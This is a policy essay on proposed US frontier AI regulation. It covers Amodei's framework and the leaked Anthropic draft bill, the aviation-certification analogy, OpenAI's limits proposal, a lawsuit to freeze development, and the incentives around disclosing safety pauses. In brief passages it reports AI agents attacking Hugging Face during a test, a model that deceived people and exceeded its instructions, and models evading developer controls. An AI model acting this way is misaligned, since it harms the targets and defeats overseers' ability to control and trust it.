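- hire an independent evaluator, with no financial ties to the company, to review its tests and reports
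- report serious safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days
- protect its weights and training systems from thieves, including foreign states

The government could block or reverse a release if it concluded from the outside tests that a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with each repeat violation. The framework also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones.

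### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model. A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner in the United States until the FAA certifies that the design meets published safety standards, and the FAA can ground aircraft already in service. The comparison is a good answer to people who would leave safety to the developers, because governments require certification even though aircraft makers have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes.

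AI developers cannot yet produce the kind of evidence the FAA requires from aircraft manufacturers, who must show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour. Engineers can support that figure with decades of data on how often pumps, sensors and engines fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often a model will deceive the people overseeing it, and METR found even Anthropic's internal risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. An AI agency would have to start with much cruder standards and revise them often.

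Aviation also shows the risk of relying on manufacturers to test their own products. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. It grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Most other regulators had grounded it sooner. The FAA had always had the power to ground the aircraft, but it depended on Boeing for much of the information it needed to use that power well.

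An AI company can switch off a model on its own computers about as easily as an airline can park a plane, but nobody can recall stolen weights. Models can also do harm before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only from release would have come too late to prevent it. Amodei allowed for some of this, writing that the most powerful systems might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aircraft and would then need stricter rules.

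### The draft bill that leaked

After some congressional offices asked Anthropic what its framework would look like as a bill, Anthropic staff wrote a draft, which Politico obtained in October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 37-page text, which would make the Commerce Department the regulator. Outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days, and a single federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The findings section, where a bill usually presents its supporting evidence, was empty.

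The court could suspend a model only in an emergency. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes this as a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated AI research, the fourth danger in the June framework, is not on that list.

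Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected to the procedure as well. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

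Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them, although in June Anthropic had wanted evaluators without financial ties. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, because it sets standards for evaluators. But he thought Anthropic's draft was better on security and on models that escape containment.

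The threshold was so high that the government could have stopped fewer models than the companies stopped on their own. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived people and exceeded its instructions, but a judge might well have found that it posed no imminent risk of 50 casualties. Such a law could help in an emergency but would leave almost every other decision to the developer.

Anthropic soon promised to revise the draft, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In a post on 7 December, which appears in Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. He said his team should not have made the text look like a complete bill, and that the text overrode state laws too broadly. He wrote that he had not read it because the company was not yet seriously trying to pass a bill.

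He did defend requiring the government to follow a set procedure, such as going to court. He argued that an agency that can block any model for any reason may approve models carelessly because nobody makes it work rigorously, while one that must justify its decisions to a court tends to be stricter in practice. The Fable 5 episode gives his argument some support, since Commerce never published its reasons and a judge would have made it explain how serious the jailbreak was.

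An agency can be required to give reasons for an order without needing a judge's approval first. The FAA, for example, can issue an emergency order that takes effect immediately, and the company can then appeal. If AI regulation worked the same way, a suspect model would stay off the market during the appeal.

According to the same post, Anthropic concluded in 2024 that SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor later vetoed, would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. Amodei wrote that the sponsor of SB 53, California's present law, had to compromise for a similar reason. If he is right, developers have had a good deal of influence over how far lawmakers limit their discretion.

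### The five principles of November

By the time he wrote that post, Amodei had asked for much more than the leaked draft contained. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei named five principles for legislation, and Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, sets out what each would involve:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not only when they release it.
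2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or outsiders it licensed, would test the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing.** The government would hold back models whose capabilities had outrun their safety and security.

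The power over training goes well beyond the June proposal. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a run without showing that harm was imminent. Anthropic's draft had required that showing for a suspension. The two differ partly because the draft put only the June framework into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said in October that the company was still working out whether and how to turn its ideas on pacing into law. Amodei has since promised that Anthropic will support all five principles.

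He cited Anthropic's delayed training run and its other voluntary measures as support. These show that a large company can follow a mild version of the rules and stay in business, but they are weaker evidence for the much stricter rules he wants.

### Limiting computing power or setting capability thresholds

In September, Amodei suggested two ways to slow the whole industry. The government could limit how much computing power companies use to make their models more capable. Or it could set capability thresholds and stop a developer from training or deploying a model beyond a threshold until the model's safety and security had caught up with its capabilities. By November he preferred thresholds because, in Parekh's account, they reward a company for making its models safer.

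If one developer has excellent safeguards and its rival has poor ones, a limit on computing power slows both equally, so the first gains nothing from its extra work on safety. A safety threshold lets the first developer continue while its rival waits, so spending on safety gets its product to market sooner.

But thresholds are much harder to enforce than limits on chips. An inspector can count chips, though the limit would need frequent tightening as researchers learned to get more from each one. The inspector would also have to tell capabilities research from safety research. Enforcing a threshold requires tests of how dangerous a model is, and Anthropic rewrote its own scaling policy partly because such tests kept giving unclear results. Much would therefore depend on the burden of proof. A model with ambiguous results would go ahead if the agency had to prove it dangerous, but would wait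 if the developer had to prove it safe.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a limit on risk itself, enforced by outside assessors. It says this would take longer to prepare and might be hard to do competently. One example is a rule that a company must keep the existential risk it creates, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, below 1% per month. A company that used its full allowance every month would run a risk of about 11% in a year. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but it is far higher than the FAA's one in a billion.

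Amodei would give decisions about blocking or pausing models to what Parekh describes as a qualified agency. The obvious federal candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation group. IFP, a Washington research group, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and developers directly. This would improve CAISI's advice but would not let it stop a training run. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of about $200 million a year on their joint evaluation work, more than twice the minimum IFP proposes for CAISI to evaluate the whole industry.

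CAISI would also need protection from its superiors, who reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations. If a minister or president can silence the agency, a developer may find it easier to lobby that official than to pass the tests.

### Why Amodei wants federal law to be a floor

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states set stricter rules in most areas. His reason was urgency, since Congress can take years to pass or amend a law and a state legislature, such as California's or New York's, may respond sooner to an unforeseen danger.

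By contrast, Anthropic's draft would have overridden the states' frontier AI laws and, Hashim reports, would have given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have strengthened the law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said that a law replacing many state safety laws should at least create a system "that can evolve in time".

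If federal law sets only a minimum standard and states can add stricter ones, the strictest state would in practice set the rule for everyone, because developers usually sell the same model across the country. That state might choose a bad rule. Amodei also thinks a company that obeys the rules should remain liable for the harm its models do, which would give it a reason to do more than the law requires.

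### Altman and Brockman's proposal

Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. It rests on two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026).

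The second principle is similar to Amodei's fifth, but the first has a different justification. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman argue people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Better safeguards alone would not resolve that concern, so Altman and Brockman would limit AI capability and raise the limit as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future.

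The essay also mentions OpenAI's September pause in training, so both companies cited their own restraint to support proposals for everyone. But Parekh points out that OpenAI names no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

He is a little unfair, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards could seriously limit developers if someone else judged the demonstration. OpenAI does not say who would judge it. It does suggest tracking progress with perplexity, which ordinarily measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. An agreed measure would be useful, but a regulator could learn little from perplexity about whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

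### What Democrats in Congress asked for

The senators who demanded action on 25 November relied on the fears of AI company employees, not on any pause by a developer. Mills (2026), in *Democrats sound alarm on AI, call for action after Axios reporting*, quotes Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the subject off until the next year. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said that Congress had to act. Mark Kelly's demand for independent examiners inside the companies is much like Amodei's third principle.

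Bernie Sanders went further than any developer and asked Congress, in a public statement rather than a bill, to pause advanced AI development immediately. The passage Mills quotes does not specify which models he would stop, who would enforce the pause or what would end it. Those details matter because halting pretraining, release or internal use would each leave different dangers in place.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. It would need either the signature of President Trump, who has so far preferred voluntary promises, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

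### The lawsuit to freeze development

On 12 November, four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (Elon Musk's AI company) from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They also want to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

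Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. The nonprofits list five practices they consider unlawful, including using AI to improve itself and trying to build superintelligence. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny reported the suit.

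These plaintiffs make more use of developers' candour than anyone else, quoting executives' warnings of catastrophe along with examples of cyberattacks by AI systems. The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but the judge would still have to find that building the models breaks the law. If the plaintiffs won, the court would then have to decide what counts as a more capable model and check that nobody was training one. An agency could do that work far better, because a court has no staff of evaluators.

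### What should happen when a company pauses?

Most of these proposals begin with a test or a dangerous model. Lawmakers also have to decide what legal effect a company's own pause should have. They could give it none, have it automatically trigger a review, or require the company to report its findings to the government whether or not it pauses.

In this example with invented figures, a test suggests that a company's new model may be dangerous. If the company carries on, its expected loss from an accident is $300 million. A six-week pause would cost $200 million in sales, but making the pause public would earn back $30 million in goodwill. A government review would cost another $100 million in delays and legal work. The table shows the company's expected cost in millions of dollars, assuming that every notice leads to a review.

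| | No legal effect | Automatic review of announced pauses | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause openly | 170 | 270 | 270 |
| Pause quietly and blame something else | 200 | 200 | 200 plus the expected penalty for concealment |
| Carry on and say nothing | 300 | 300 | 300 plus the expected penalty for concealment |

If a pause has no legal effect, the company does best by pausing openly. The public hears about the danger, but the government has no right to see the test, and a company that has found no danger can gain the same goodwill by claiming it has. It is also hard to guarantee that a pause will have no legal consequences. Plaintiffs already quote executives' warnings in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from the two companies that talk most about safety.

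Automatically reviewing any model whose developer announces a pause sensibly sends inspectors to a model that its own developer is worried about. But the review adds $100 million to the cost of pausing openly, so the company does best by hiding its concerns and blaming the pause on a chip shortage. The company still holds the model back, but the government never learns why, and rivals with similar models get no warning.

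Harsher consequences make this worse. If a review could lead to an open-ended ban with an expected cost of $400 million, pausing publicly would cost $570 million. A company that could not hide its pause, perhaps because too many employees would know, would do better to carry on and accept the $300 million risk, so the law would discourage the caution it was supposed to support.

Automatically reviewing a company when it pauses a model also burdens that company but not competitors that keep going. Congress could correct this by having the agency review comparable models at every developer whenever one of them pauses. Some companies might then announce pauses just to trigger reviews of their competitors, so the agency should ask to see the test result that prompted the pause before it widens the review.

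A duty to notify requires the company to report the dangerous result whatever it does next, so it can avoid a review only by hiding the result. In this example, hiding it saves the company $70 million. For reporting to be cheaper, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed that amount. If the chance is 10%, the fine must be more than $700 million. If evaluators inside the company raise the chance to 50%, anything over $140 million is enough.

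California's maximum fine is far too small in either case. The European maximum, 3% of worldwide revenue, would be large enough for a company with revenue above about $23 billion, even with a 10% chance of detection. But neither jurisdiction yet requires developers to report a pause.

Anthropic's leaked draft included a duty of this kind but put it on the evaluators, who would have had to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing an assessment that found an imminent risk. That makes concealment harder, because the evaluators did not build the model. But the deadline starts only when the assessment ends, and an evaluator paid by the developer has a reason not to hurry. With assessments every 180 days, a danger that appeared just after one could also go unreported for about six months.

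A better notice would come from both the developer and its evaluators, within days of the finding. It would include the test result, what the company had stopped, and what had to change before work resumed. A second notice would follow when work resumed. Because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, the notices would also deter false claims of caution, such as blaming safety for a delay caused by a late delivery of chips.

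Lawmakers can also make it less risky to report mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and other aviation workers. The FAA generally does not punish pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days, though crimes and accidents are excluded. NASA runs the scheme because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could take away their licences.

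Congress could offer developers something similar by waiving fines for problems they report promptly and barring the use of those reports in private lawsuits. In the example, if these protections cut the cost of a review from $100 million to $30 million, an open pause would cost no more than a quiet one, and even a small risk of a fine for concealment would make disclosure cheaper. A company that discloses a dangerous result in time should avoid a penalty for it, but the agency should still be able to order it to stop training the model.
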